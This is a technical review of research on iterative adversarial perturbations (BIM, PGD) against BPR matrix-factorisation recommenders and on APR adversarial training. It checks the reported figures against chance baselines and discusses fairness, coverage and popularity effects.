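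On MovieLens, those group figures conflict with the main results. After the single step they average 0.043, a loss of about 4%, and the separate figures for men and women agree with that. The main results give 0.0368 for the same model and perturbation, a loss of 18%. For Last.fm the two sets of figures match. Neither version of the paper mentions the conflict, and Merra prints both sets unchanged in his thesis. The single-step loss on MovieLens is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four, and any estimate of how much more damage iteration does there is uncertain too.

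### Why the random start made no difference

BIM and PGD did almost equal damage. On Last.fm, their average recall@10 was 0.0194 and 0.0177 respectively, a difference of about five users out of 2,847. On MovieLens, both averaged 0.0353.

Anelli and colleagues attribute the contrast with image classifiers to BPR's gradients, which are computed from differences between pairs of items. They say this makes BPR less sensitive to starting values than a deep network, but they didn't test it. One test would be to train the same matrix factorisation with a loss that scores items one at a time and see whether PGD then has an advantage.

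The random start may have added little for simpler reasons. The inner product is a much smoother function than a deep network, so the gradient at the trained parameters may already point in a useful direction. He and colleagues had also shown that random noise of modest length does little to these models by itself. Or the unreported range of the random start may have been too narrow to matter.

### Whether iteration needs only a fifth of the budget

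In a second experiment on Last.fm, Anelli and colleagues held the number of steps at 25 and varied ε from 0.001 to 10. The claim that iteration does the same damage with a fifth of the budget comes from this experiment.

The two budgets are in different units, so it is better to compare how far each attack can move a vector. With a step size of ε/4, 25 steps can move it by at most 6.25ε. At the reported match of ε ≈ 0.1, that is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the single step.

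If recomputing the gradient brought no benefit over short distances, and damage depended only on how far the vectors moved, the iterative methods would match the single step when 6.25ε = 0.5, at ε = 0.08. Anelli and colleagues tested 0.075 and 0.1, with nothing in between, and report the match at roughly 0.1. Their result is about what one would expect if iteration had no advantage in this range.

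They add that the match comes at the same ε for the adversarially trained model, and they take this to show that the saving doesn't depend on the recommender. But the same pattern would appear if the perturbations matched because they moved the parameters equally far. Two models can lose very different amounts of performance from a given movement and still have their curves cross where the movements are equally long.

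Measuring both perturbations by their largest coordinate doesn't support the factor of five either. If the single step, of length 0.5, is spread over 64 coordinates about as unevenly as random noise, its largest coordinate changes by around 0.15, compared with the 0.1 allowed to BIM and PGD.

These figures are upper limits on how far the vectors moved, not measured distances. If successive steps changed direction, the vectors ended up less than 0.625 from where they began, and iteration may have had a real advantage. Recording the L2 length of the final perturbation would settle this.

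The same problem affects the main comparison at ε = 0.5, where 25 steps can move a vector by up to 3.125, more than six times as far as the single step. When He and colleagues lengthened the single step from 0.5 to 2, without any recomputation, the loss rose from 26.3% to 78.0% on Gowalla and from 9.5% to 55.7% on Pinterest. These figures can't be carried over to Last.fm, because the datasets differ and nDCG was measured over 100 places. They do suggest that a good part of the gap between 40% and 96%, though not necessarily all of it, might close if the single step went equally far.

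### Variety in the recommendations

Accuracy on Last.fm fell quickly and then stayed low, but the variety of recommended artists rose and then fell. The unperturbed model recommended 6,220 different artists across its users' top-ten lists. After 25 steps of BIM, Anelli and colleagues counted 10,928, an increase of 76%. The number then fell to a minimum of 1,948.

At the peak, each recommended artist appeared in an average of 2.6 lists, compared with 4.6 before the perturbation. At the minimum, each appeared in about 15. The perturbed model therefore gave different users a wide assortment of unsuitable artists around step 25, and later gave many users the same unsuitable ones. nDCG is close to zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

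Anelli and colleagues suggest that after 70 or more steps the perturbation makes the model recommend a few items that no user will like. They don't trace how this happens, but the gradients could explain it. Even after the perturbation has reversed most pairs, each further step moves a user's vector towards the unchosen items in her triples, and moves those items' vectors towards the users for whom they were drawn. As a result, directions that many users share grow the most. If one such direction dominated the embeddings, the same items would rank at the top for nearly every user.

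Averaged over the iterations, coverage on MovieLens fell from 2,247 films to 1,189 under BIM and 1,213 under PGD. The single-step perturbation changed coverage only slightly, raising it to 2,433 on MovieLens and lowering it to 5,645 on Last.fm.

Shannon entropy supplements the count by measuring how evenly the recommendations spread over items. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H items appearing equally often. On Last.fm it fell from 11.35 to an average of 10.17 under BIM, or from the equivalent of about 2,600 artists to about 1,150. On MovieLens it fell more steeply, from the equivalent of about 790 films to 170. The 10.17 for Last.fm appears as 1.17 in the 2021 version, which must be a misprint. Every list contains ten different items, so no item can take more than a tenth of the places, and the entropy can't drop below log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

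Anelli and colleagues also measure novelty with expected free discovery, which rewards relevant recommendations from the less popular part of the catalogue. On Last.fm it fell by 40% after the single-step perturbation and by 94% on average under PGD, while nDCG fell by 40% and 95%. Because expected free discovery counts only relevant items, it largely repeats the accuracy result.

### Denser data and more active users

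Anelli and colleagues then asked which properties of a dataset make a model easier to damage. They removed users and items with fewer than k interactions, for ten values of k between 10 and 100, and trained a model on each resulting sample. A higher k gives denser data, meaning that a larger share of possible user–item pairs have an interaction.

PGD reduced nDCG less in denser MovieLens samples. It cut nDCG by 43.79% in a sample with a density of 0.0507 and by 28.90% in one with a density of 0.1387, a difference of almost 15 percentage points. The trend across all ten samples is weaker. Anelli and colleagues fitted a straight line with a slope of −96.10, which corresponds to a difference of 8.5 points between those two densities.

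They also report that damage increases with a dataset's size (users times items) and its shape (users divided by items). But removing the less active users and the rarer items makes a dataset both smaller and denser, and the findings on size and density come from the same ten samples, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Removing items also changes the ranking task, since fewer items compete with the held-out one.

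He and colleagues found the same pattern. Performance fell most at every budget on Gowalla, the sparsest of their three datasets, and least on Pinterest, the densest. Sparsity is again confounded with catalogue size, because Gowalla has the largest catalogue and Pinterest the smallest.

Anelli and colleagues attribute the protection to greater interdependence between users and items. Their explanation is consistent with shared items limiting the adversary, since an item with three listeners is easier to target than one with many.

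If that is right, users with few interactions should also lose more, and on MovieLens they do. In the group results of the 2021 version, the quarter of users with the fewest interactions lost 72% of their nDCG@10 after 150 steps of PGD, and the next three quarters lost 59%, 53% and 48%. Under BIM the losses followed the same order but ranged more widely, from 77% to 30%. On Last.fm every group lost between 96% and 98% under PGD, and the most active users lost slightly more than the least active. These groups had so little accuracy left that the Last.fm results are weak evidence either way.

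The density experiment appears only in the 2020 version. In the 2021 version and in Merra's thesis, an analysis of fairness takes its place.

### Fairness measures

The fairness analysis tests whether 150 steps of BIM or PGD harm some groups more than others. On Last.fm, the unperturbed model served men better than women, with an nDCG@10 of 0.218 against 0.143. The single-step perturbation reduced both scores by about 40%. After PGD, the score was 0.004 for men and 0.006 for women, so women were nominally ahead, though both groups had lost nearly all of their original nDCG.

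The loss of accuracy affects any fairness measure that compares accuracy between groups. Anelli and colleagues' nDCG-based measure, where zero means equal treatment, fell from 0.051 to 0.001 for gender on Last.fm. By that measure, PGD made the recommender almost perfectly fair, because the recommendations became equally bad for everyone. A second measure, which compares the model's predicted scores regardless of recommendation quality, roughly doubled from 0.147 to 0.290.

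Anelli and colleagues conclude that a single-step perturbation might go unnoticed by someone monitoring only the accuracy-based measures, and that the score-based measure is more sensitive to any attack. The second claim holds for the iterative methods but is doubtful for the single step, which changed the score-based measure too little to alert anyone, from 0.147 to 0.141 for gender on Last.fm and from 0.618 to 0.614 for the activity groups on MovieLens.

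### Replications and neighbouring tests

Other researchers have confirmed the single-step result on several kinds of model. Merra cites Yuan and colleagues for autoencoder recommenders (neural networks that learn to reconstruct a user's history), Chen and Li for tensor factorisation, and Tang and colleagues for a recommender that uses product images. Anelli and colleagues also confirmed it in their Last.fm experiment.

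The multi-step result has no such support. The 2020 paper, the 2021 paper and the thesis chapter all report the same experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, a multi-step test on the parameters of a graph-based or sequential recommender, or a comparison of single-step and iterative perturbations at the same L2 length. Anelli and colleagues note that their method would work on any recommender trained with BPR, but they tested it only on matrix factorisation. Uptake has been modest, with 15 Scopus citations listed in their university's record of the paper.

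Later work on parameter perturbations has focused on using them in training. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, describes methods that extend the perturbations to the deeper layers of neural recommenders or adjust them to each user's vulnerability. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), which analyses such training theoretically, still derives the perturbation from a single linear approximation of the loss and gets the same normalised step as He and colleagues.

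Some researchers have run iterative or gradient-based tests on other models, but they perturbed something other than the parameters. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (2024) covers three recommenders that learn from a graph linking users to items. The perturbation adds or deletes links in up to 200 rounds. Two of the three recommenders, LightGCN and NGCF, rank items using learned user and item embeddings, so a multi-step parameter test on them looks feasible.

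*Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) studies sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of her earlier ones. It uses a gradient on the item embeddings to pick a harmful direction, then replaces items in the user's history with the nearest real items in that direction. Its training method works best with an ε between 10 and 20. The matrix factorisation experiments used 0.5, but a value of ε means little without the scale of the embeddings it applies to.

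The closest thing to a comparison of limits comes from a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the rewards its recommendations earn. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2021) reports the norm used for each limit, ε. On Amazon data about beauty products, a single-step attack left an nDCG of 2.695 with an L1 limit of 0.1 (on the sum of the absolute changes) and 4.567 with an L2 limit of 1.0. The attack with the larger ε did less damage, even though any change within the first limit is also within the second if both apply to the same vector. This can happen because a single step may not find the worst change its limit allows.

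## Whether the perturbed model ranks worse than chance

Fifty steps of PGD reduce the Last.fm model's nDCG@10 from 0.2033 to 0.0051, low enough that Anelli and colleagues compare the perturbed model with a recommender that orders items at random. Random ranking has an expected score above zero, which depends on the size of the catalogue. On both datasets, that score is far lower than any they report for the perturbed model.

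### How the wording changes

In the results section of the 2020 paper, Anelli and colleagues write that after about 25 steps the model "starts to perform similar to the random recommender" and has lost everything it had learned about individual users. They later call it "as bad as a random recommender" in accuracy and "even worse" on the other measures, which include coverage and entropy. In the conclusion, they drop this distinction and write that the performance of undefended models "becomes worse than a random recommender".

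In the results section of the 2021 version, Anelli and colleagues make the milder claim that the model is as bad as a random recommender on both kinds of measure, but they keep "worse than a random recommender" in the conclusion. Merra's thesis has the same mismatch. None of the three results sections reports accuracy below that of random ranking, and the stronger claim appears only in the conclusions.

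None of the three gives a number for the random recommender either. It appears as a dotted line in the Last.fm charts, and there is no such chart for MovieLens.

### What random ranking scores

Suppose a user has N candidate items, excluding those in her training data, and one of these N items is her held-out item. A random order puts the held-out item in each position with probability 1/N, so it lands in the top ten with probability 10/N, which is also the expected recall@10.

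For nDCG@10, the expected score adds up the credit for the ten places:

(1/N) × (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … + 0.29) = 4.54/N.

On Last.fm, N averages about 32,840 of the 33,164 artists. On MovieLens, where the average user has about 166 ratings, it is about 3,540 of the 3,706 films.

| Expected result of random ranking | Last.fm | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| recall@10 | 0.00030 | 0.0028 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.00014 | 0.0013 |
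| Users whose held-out item is in the top ten | 0.9 of 2,847 | 17 of 6,040 |

These chance levels and the comparisons below are recalculated from published figures and do not appear in the papers. Anelli and colleagues report an nDCG of 0.0051 on Last.fm after 50 steps of PGD, which is about 37 times the chance level. After 25 steps, where they first describe the model as similar to random, nDCG is 58 times chance. The MovieLens average under PGD, 0.0172, is about 13 times chance, although the early steps raise that average.

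The calculation assumes that the model ranked every item outside the user's history, and Anelli and colleagues describe no filtering beyond removing the items in that history. Some researchers save time by ranking the held-out item against a small random sample instead, which would raise the chance level. The Last.fm result of 0.0051 would match chance only if each user had about 890 candidate items, and the MovieLens result of 0.0172 only if each had about 260.

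Using the average N for every user introduces a much smaller error, because users with long histories have only slightly fewer candidates and so a slightly higher chance level. Even leaving the training items in the list would lower the chance level by only 1% on Last.fm and about 4% on MovieLens.

The chart's scale probably explains why the two results looked alike. In Merra's copy, the nDCG axis runs from 0 to 0.25. The gap between 0.0051 and 0.00014 is 2% of that height, or a millimetre on a chart five centimetres tall. A logarithmic axis would have clearly separated the two lines.

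The perturbed model scored 37 times chance but still ranked very badly. Its average nDCG of 0.0051 over 2,847 users adds up to about 14.5. This means it put the held-out artist in the top ten for somewhere between 15 users, if the artist always came first, and 50 users, if the artist always came tenth. The intact model did so for 883 users. The perturbation therefore made the recommender useless in practice, but did not bring it down to chance.

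### Later steps and smaller groups

The model might have reached chance later in the run. The published curves continue to 300 steps, but the last printed values come from step 150 and include nDCG@10 for the four activity groups. Dividing Merra's PGD figures by the chance levels above gives:

| Quarter of users | Last.fm nDCG@10 | Multiple of chance | MovieLens nDCG@10 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
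| Least active | 0.007 | 51 | 0.022 | 17 |
| Second | 0.005 | 36 | 0.018 | 14 |
| Third | 0.004 | 29 | 0.015 | 12 |
| Most active | 0.004 | 29 | 0.012 | 9 |

The multiples are approximate. A printed 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, and the last MovieLens multiple is a little too high because the most active users have fewer films left to rank. Even so, no group's multiple is close to 1 under PGD.

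The lowest score in any group is 0.002, for the most active Last.fm users after BIM, which is about 14 times chance. The group has roughly 710 users, so that score could come from hits for just two to six of them. A random recommender would get two or more hits in a group of this size about 2% of the time, so this score on its own is weak evidence that the group was still above chance, especially as it is the lowest of several.

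On Last.fm, nDCG under PGD was about the same at step 150 as at step 50, so there is no sign that it was still falling. To reach the chance level by step 300, it would then have had to fall by a factor of about 36. The data behind the published curves would show whether it did.

### Too few expected hits on Last.fm

Even if the Last.fm curve had reached exactly zero, that wouldn't have shown that the model was worse than random. A random recommender would average 0.9 hits among the 2,847 users, so it would have none in about 42% of trials. The test would need about 9,800 users to bring that below 5%.

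MovieLens allows a better test, since its catalogue is about a ninth of the size and it has twice as many users. Random ranking would average 17 hits there and get ten or fewer just under 5% of the time, so ten hits from a perturbed model would be some evidence that it ranks below chance. Based on the averages Anelli and colleagues give, the model under PGD had about 213 hits.

On the same Last.fm users, AUC could detect quite a small drop below chance, while recall@10 can't detect a drop of any size. Under random ranking, one user's AUC is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The average over 2,847 users has a standard deviation of only 0.0054, so an average AUC below about 0.491 would be hard to attribute to luck.

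### Coverage is below random from the start

According to the 2020 results section, the model becomes "even worse" than random on measures other than accuracy. This is true of coverage, but the model's coverage was already worse than random before the perturbations.

A random recommender shows a particular artist to a particular Last.fm user with probability of about 10/33,164. The probability that none of the 2,847 users gets that artist is

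(1 − 10/33,164)^2,847 ≈ 0.42.

The other 58% of the catalogue, about 19,100 artists, would appear in at least one list, if we ignore the small effect of removing artists that users already had. The coverage axis in Merra's chart extends to 20,000, so a baseline of about 19,100 would fit on it, even though no printed model result exceeds 10,928.

The intact model covers 6,220 artists, about a third of the random level. Coverage rose towards random over the first 25 steps of BIM but later fell to a minimum of 1,948, about a tenth of the random level. The perturbed model therefore ends up much further below random than the intact model, but coverage below random is not in itself a sign of damage, because the intact model is below random too.

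On MovieLens, random lists would show nearly all 3,706 films, because the 6,040 users' lists have 60,400 places in total. The intact model showed 2,247. Random lists would also have higher entropy, about 14.1 bits on Last.fm compared with 11.35 for the intact model.

Random ranking is a natural lower reference point for accuracy, but its coverage and entropy are close to the highest possible, and a recommender that has learned anything about what people like will normally score lower on both. Anelli and colleagues (2021) are also wrong to write that the perturbed model is as bad as random on these measures. This understates the loss, since the model's coverage at its minimum is far below that of random ranking.

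A random recommender should score close to zero on expected free discovery, the novelty measure, because it makes hardly any relevant recommendations. The perturbed Last.fm model averaged 0.0284 under PGD, so this measure gives no reason to think that it did worse than random either.

### How a ranking can fall below chance

Below-chance ranking is still possible. Iteration can reverse the order of two items and then keep pushing their scores apart, as the single worked triple showed. If it did that to most pairs that include the held-out item, the item would fall near the bottom of the list and AUC would drop below 0.5.

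Changing the sign of every coordinate of a user's embedding also changes the sign of all her scores, which reverses her ranking. Doing this for every user would turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1. Each coordinate changes by twice its trained size, so the reversal fits inside the box used for BIM and PGD whenever all the user's coordinates lie between −0.25 and 0.25. Anelli and colleagues don't report the size of the trained embeddings, so it is not known how many meet this condition.

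A model reversed in this way retains all the information it learned, because reading its lists from the bottom up would recover the original recommendations. A model that had lost all its information about users' preferences would have an AUC of about 0.5. Anelli and colleagues describe the same result both as losing everything and as ranking below chance, but these are different outcomes.

We can't tell from the published nDCG which of them is nearer the truth. An nDCG@10 of 0.0051 means that at most about 50 users had the held-out artist in their top ten. The average AUC would be about 0.02 if that artist came last for all the other users, and almost 1 if it came eleventh. So the perturbed model could be well above chance at the top of the list and below chance over the whole list.

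The accuracy on training pairs that He and colleagues report suggests that a single perturbation step preserves most of the ranking order. There is no similar figure for 25 or 150 steps.

### What works against a reversal

The adversary raises the loss on training pairs, but the chosen items in those pairs never appear in the test, so the accuracy measures do not reflect the most direct part of the damage. If a user has 328 artists in her training data, for example, the perturbation lowers her scores for all of them, but the experimenters remove those artists before they look at her top ten.

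The held-out artist is missing from the user's training data, so BPR treats it as an artist she did not choose. If it is the unchosen item in one of her triples, the adversary raises its score. Each sample draws one random unchosen artist for each of her 328 interactions, and the chance that the held-out artist is among them is about 1%. On MovieLens, the equivalent chance is between 4% and 5%.

This rarely gets the held-out item into the top ten, because the adversary also raises the scores of the other sampled items. But it affects where the ranking would settle. Suppose the perturbation erased every preference and filled the user's top ten with unchosen items from her triples. Each unseen item, including the held-out one, is equally likely to be sampled into that top ten, so recall@10 would be 10/N, exactly the chance level.

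The adversary can push the held-out item below chance only indirectly, through the embeddings that the item shares with training pairs. Reversing nearly all the training pairs therefore does not necessarily reverse the held-out ones.

### Results by item popularity

Popular items offer more resistance, at least on MovieLens. Merra divides the items into four groups by popularity and reports nDCG for each after 150 steps:

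| Popularity group | Perturbation | MovieLens before | MovieLens after | Last.fm before | Last.fm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | BIM | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.004 |
| Most popular | PGD | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| Second most popular | PGD | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Third most popular | PGD | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Least popular | PGD | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

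On MovieLens, the most popular films kept 59% of their score under PGD and 56% under BIM, while the other three groups lost almost all of theirs. On Last.fm, the most popular artists kept only 2% under PGD and 4% under BIM.

One possible reason is that the average film has about 270 ratings and the average artist has about 28 listeners, so shared items should limit the adversary more on MovieLens. This fits the earlier finding on denser data, but the datasets also differ in catalogue size and in how the experimenters chose the held-out item, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

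The popularity figures are also inconsistent with the overall scores. On Last.fm, the highest of the four initial scores is 0.092, but the same model's overall nDCG is 0.2033, and no ordinary average of four groups can exceed the highest of them. On MovieLens, the figures would average out to the overall 0.0447 only if fewer than 4% of the held-out films came from the most popular quarter, which is hard to believe. Merra must have calculated or scaled these scores differently, and he doesn't explain how. It is still informative to compare one group's scores before and after the perturbation, but not to compare them with the chance level.

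The zeros could mean that the perturbed MovieLens model is worse than random for some users, even though its average over all users is 13 times chance. If the model mostly recommends popular films, a user whose held-out film is obscure will almost never find it in her top ten, whereas a random recommender would place it there with a probability of about 10 in 3,540. On the ordinary scale, a printed 0.000 would mean a score below 0.0005, less than half the chance level of 0.0013. Confirming this would require the scores on that scale and the number of held-out films in each group.

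### The baselines that are missing

A recommender can beat random ranking without knowing anything about individual users. Rendle and colleagues' Netflix calculation showed how well a single popularity ranking can perform.

Showing every user the same ten artists could account for the hits that remain on Last.fm after PGD. As a rough example, suppose each of the ten has been heard by a fifth of the users, so that the average user has heard two of them. If she has 329 artists in her history and the experimenters hold out one at random, the chance that it is one of those two is 2/329, or 0.6%. Over 2,847 users, that comes to about 17 hits. The model had between 15 and 50 hits after 50 steps of PGD.

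The listener share in this example is invented, but the example shows that a model can rank well above chance after losing all its information about individual tastes. If that happened here, Anelli and colleagues would be right that the personal information was lost, but the model would not resemble a random recommender. Comparing it with a popularity-only recommender on the same held-out items would show how much of its remaining accuracy is personal.

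AUC at each step is also missing. An average AUC that settled near 0.5 would fit a model that ranks at random, and one clearly below 0.5 would support the claim in the conclusions that the model ranks worse than chance. If AUC stayed high while nDCG collapsed, the perturbation would mainly have scrambled the top of the list. However, a model could also keep a high AUC simply by continuing to rank unpopular items low.

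Neither comparison looks difficult to run, because the Elliot framework can test both single-step and multi-step perturbations at each validation epoch. MovieLens would be the better dataset to start with, because a below-chance result there could show up in recall@10 as well as AUC.

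## How adversarial training holds up against iterative perturbations

He et al. introduced the single-step perturbation together with a defence against it, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). APR perturbs a model throughout training so that the model learns to rank items correctly despite the perturbation. AMF, the matrix-factorisation model trained with APR, loses little accuracy under the single-step perturbation. Under iterative perturbations, it keeps far more accuracy than BPR-MF on Last.fm but only slightly more on MovieLens.

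### How APR trains a model

APR minimises a sum of two losses:

L(Θ) + λ·L(Θ + Δ)

Here L is the BPR loss, Θ stands for the current embeddings, Δ is a single-step perturbation of them, and λ sets how much the perturbed loss counts. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model with ordinary BPR until its accuracy levels off.
2. Draw a triple (u, i, j).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for this triple and move each of its three vectors a distance ε along its own gradient. These movements are Δ.
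4. Hold Δ fixed, compute the gradient of the two-part loss with respect to Θ, and update Θ to lower that loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with a new Δ each time, until the model converges or its accuracy on validation data starts to fall.

He and colleagues use batches of 512 triples. They sum the gradients over each batch and give every user and item in it a separate perturbation of length ε. They start from a BPR-trained model because they think ordinary training is enough until a model begins to overfit, and that perturbations help only after that.

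The worked triple has a margin of 3, so BPR gives it a weight of only 0.047 and barely separates the two items further. A single adversarial step of 0.5 cuts the margin to 1, where the weight is 0.27, nearly six times as large. Because APR's second loss is computed at this smaller margin, APR keeps separating the items long after BPR would have nearly stopped.

Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) tracked these weights during training in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, using Amazon purchases and MovieLens 100K, a smaller set of film ratings. After a few epochs of BPR, more than 85% of the Amazon triples and 65% of the MovieLens triples had weights below 0.01, meaning a margin above 4.6. Once APR began, the perturbed loss gave much larger weights. Even after 100 epochs of APR on Amazon, fewer than 10% of triples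 had a perturbed weight below 0.1, so most perturbed margins were still under 2.2.

### Accuracy and resistance to a single step

To measure the effect on accuracy, He and colleagues trained a model with BPR for 1,000 epochs, then continued one copy with APR and another with BPR. The extra BPR training made little difference, while APR improved accuracy on all three datasets. They then applied single-step perturbations of three lengths to AMF. The last three columns show how much nDCG@100 it lost:

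| Dataset | BPR-MF nDCG@100 | AMF nDCG@100 | AMF loss at ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.0420 | 0.0465 | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 0.0886 | 0.0938 | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 0.1878 | 0.2212 | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |

AMF scored 11.2% higher than BPR-MF, averaged over nDCG and recall at 50 and 100 places. It also beat a neural recommender with many more parameters by an average of 2.9%. An AMF model with 32 coordinates per embedding had higher recall than a BPR-MF model with 64 on every dataset. The gains were smaller with very short embeddings, which He and colleagues attribute to small models having less capacity to overfit.

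AMF was trained with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. When tested on Gowalla at the same ε, BPR-MF had a loss of 26.3% and AMF had a loss of 2.9%. Across the three datasets, APR prevented between 73% and 89% of the loss at ε = 0.5, but only between 51% and 63% at ε = 2. The protection weakens when the perturbation is larger than in training, even if the adversary takes only one step.

### AMF under many steps

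Anelli and colleagues trained their BPR-MF model for 1,000 epochs with BPR, then for another 1,000 with APR. The undefended model used BPR for all 2,000 epochs. They set λ to 1, following He and colleagues, but don't state the ε they used in training.

The table gives nDCG@10 for both models. The BIM and PGD figures are averages over the iterations, and all perturbations have ε = 0.5 in their own units.

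| Perturbation | Last.fm, BPR-MF | Last.fm, AMF | MovieLens, BPR-MF | MovieLens, AMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2033 | 0.2421 | 0.0447 | 0.0462 |
| Single step | 0.1216 | 0.2147 | 0.0368 | 0.0419 |
| BIM | 0.0111 | 0.1010 | 0.0174 | 0.0228 |
| PGD | 0.0100 | 0.1030 | 0.0172 | 0.0231 |

On Last.fm, AMF lost 11% of its nDCG to the single-step perturbation, 58% to BIM and 57% to PGD. On MovieLens, it lost 9%, 51% and 50%. PGD's random start made no real difference, as with BPR-MF.

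APR's advantage under BIM was much larger on Last.fm than on MovieLens. On Last.fm, the perturbed AMF model had nine times the nDCG of the perturbed BPR-MF model and ranked the held-out item in the top ten for about 468 users, compared with 55. On MovieLens, AMF had 1.3 times the nDCG and did so for about 291 users, compared with 213. BPR-MF had more room to improve on Last.fm because BIM had removed almost all its accuracy there.

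AMF's nDCG on Last.fm levelled off well above zero under PGD. It was 0.1448 after 20 steps, 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50. Merra reports results after 150 steps for four groups of users, which average 0.092, or 38% of the original nDCG. BPR-MF had fallen to 0.005 by then. On MovieLens, the same average is 0.021 for AMF and 0.017 for BPR-MF.

On average, AMF stays far above random ranking under BIM, at about 730 times the chance level on Last.fm and 18 times on MovieLens.

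APR's benefit against single-step perturbations on MovieLens is also uncertain, because the results conflict on whether BPR-MF lost 18% or about 4%. AMF, the defended model, lost 9% in the main results and about 10% in Merra's group figures, so if the lower BPR-MF figure is right, AMF is more fragile than BPR-MF. The two AMF figures roughly agree, which suggests that the error is in one of the BPR-MF results.

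Users with long histories again lost less nDCG. On Last.fm, the least active quarter of users kept 31% of their nDCG after 150 steps of PGD against AMF, and the most active quarter kept 43%. On MovieLens, the shares were 31% and 69%.

The density of the whole dataset, however, had almost no effect on how much accuracy AMF lost under PGD. The line that Anelli and colleagues fitted to the losses in the ten MovieLens samples has a slope of −3.65, a drop of only 0.3 percentage points over the range of densities, compared with 8.5 points for BPR-MF. They conclude that the properties of the dataset matter less once a model has been trained with APR. But the slope doesn't show how large the losses are, since a model that lost half its accuracy at every density would also have a slope of zero.

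### A shift towards popular items

APR also changes which items a model recommends even when the model isn't perturbed. In Anelli and colleagues' experiments, the number of different artists in the top-ten lists fell from 6,220 with BPR-MF to 3,847 with AMF, and the number of films fell from 2,247 to 1,486. Entropy also fell, from the equivalent of about 2,600 equally common artists to about 1,000.

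The later study by Anelli and colleagues gives a formal argument for why this happens. They call the most popular 20% of items the short head and the rest the long tail. For each training triple, the update raises the chosen item's score and lowers the unchosen item's score. Chosen items come from users' histories, so they are often popular, while unchosen items are drawn uniformly from the catalogue, regardless of popularity.

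On MovieLens 100K, for example, short-head (popular) films account for 64.5% of the ratings. In 1,000 triples, a short-head film is the chosen item about 645 times and the unchosen item about 200 times, ignoring the small effect of excluding films the user has already rated. A long-tail film is chosen about 355 times and unchosen about 800 times. If every triple had the same weight, short-head films would receive a net 445 upward pushes and long-tail films a net 445 downward pushes.

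(The paper states that an unchosen item is equally likely to come from the short head and the long tail. This is true of individual items but not of the two groups, since the long tail is four times as large. The argument survives the correction.)

The imbalance also exists in BPR, but APR makes it last longer because the perturbed loss keeps the weights high after those of the ordinary loss have fallen. Anelli and colleagues define a group's global update as the total weight of triples in which its items are chosen, minus the total weight of those in which they are unchosen. They argue from the sampling probabilities that the short head will have the larger global update.

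Whether the imbalance persists has to be measured, because the sampling probabilities don't account for differences in the triples' weights. If the model already ranks popular items high, triples in which they are the chosen item may have very small weights, and a few heavy triples can outweigh many light ones.

Anelli and colleagues measured it on Amazon and MovieLens 100K. The per-item sum was positive for short-head items and negative for long-tail items. The gap between the two groups was wide early in BPR training, nearly closed in the second half, and widened again when APR began. They compare the plot to a wine glass. The timing supports their claim that APR restarts a process that BPR had almost finished.

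Merra's thesis extends the comparison to five datasets, including a different and smaller Last.fm sample of 1,892 listeners. Coverage here is the percentage of the catalogue that appears in at least one top-50 list, and the last column is the percentage of recommendations that come from the long tail:

| Dataset | Density | Change in nDCG@50 | Coverage, BPR → APR | Long-tail share, BPR → APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
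| MovieLens 100K | 6.3% | +3.2% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 28.9% → 28.4% |
| MovieLens 1M | 4.5% | +4.7% | 76.2% → 70.8% | 18.2% → 14.1% |
| Amazon | 0.77% | +4.6% | 99.4% → 90.6% | 35.4% → 28.3% |
| Last.fm (small) | 0.28% | +3.9% | 20.0% → 18.1% | 0.9% → 0.7% |
| Yelp | 0.11% | +7.5% | 77.7% → 44.4% | 14.3% → 5.9% |

Accuracy rose and the long-tail share fell on every dataset, though hardly at all on MovieLens 100K. The sparser the dataset, the larger the relative drop in coverage. This doesn't establish that sparsity is the cause, because the five datasets also differ in many other ways.

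The accuracy gains may be somewhat inflated. Merra tried 20 combinations of ε and λ for APR and reports the one with the best recall, apparently selected on the same test data used to report the gains, but tried only three learning rates for BPR. The results for other combinations followed no common pattern across datasets, though most combinations gave less novel recommendations than BPR. The settings that improved accuracy did not improve novelty.

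Merra's separate results for popular (short-head) and obscure (long-tail) items help explain where the extra accuracy comes from. They measure how often items that users liked reach the top 50. On Yelp, APR raised this rate from 15.5% to 17.5% for the short head and lowered it from 2.2% to 1.2% for the long tail. These rates are consistent with the overall recall if about 58% of the held-out businesses belong to the short head. On that basis, APR found roughly 300 more popular businesses that users had gone on to review, and 110 fewer obscure ones.

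MovieLens 100K and 1M show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On Amazon and the small Last.fm sample, the rate for the long tail stayed the same and all the improvement came from the short head. APR did not get better at finding items outside the most popular fifth on any of the five datasets.

Popularity may also explain some of the accuracy that AMF keeps under attack. In the main Last.fm experiment, BIM reduced the entropy of AMF's recommendations to the equivalent of about 150 equally common artists on average, out of a catalogue of 33,164. The figure for the perturbed BPR-MF model was about 1,150. After 150 steps, the most popular quarter of artists kept 43% of their nDCG with AMF, compared with 4% or less with BPR-MF. On MovieLens, AMF kept 59% or 60% for the most popular films, hardly better than the 56% and 59% that BPR-MF kept without a defence.

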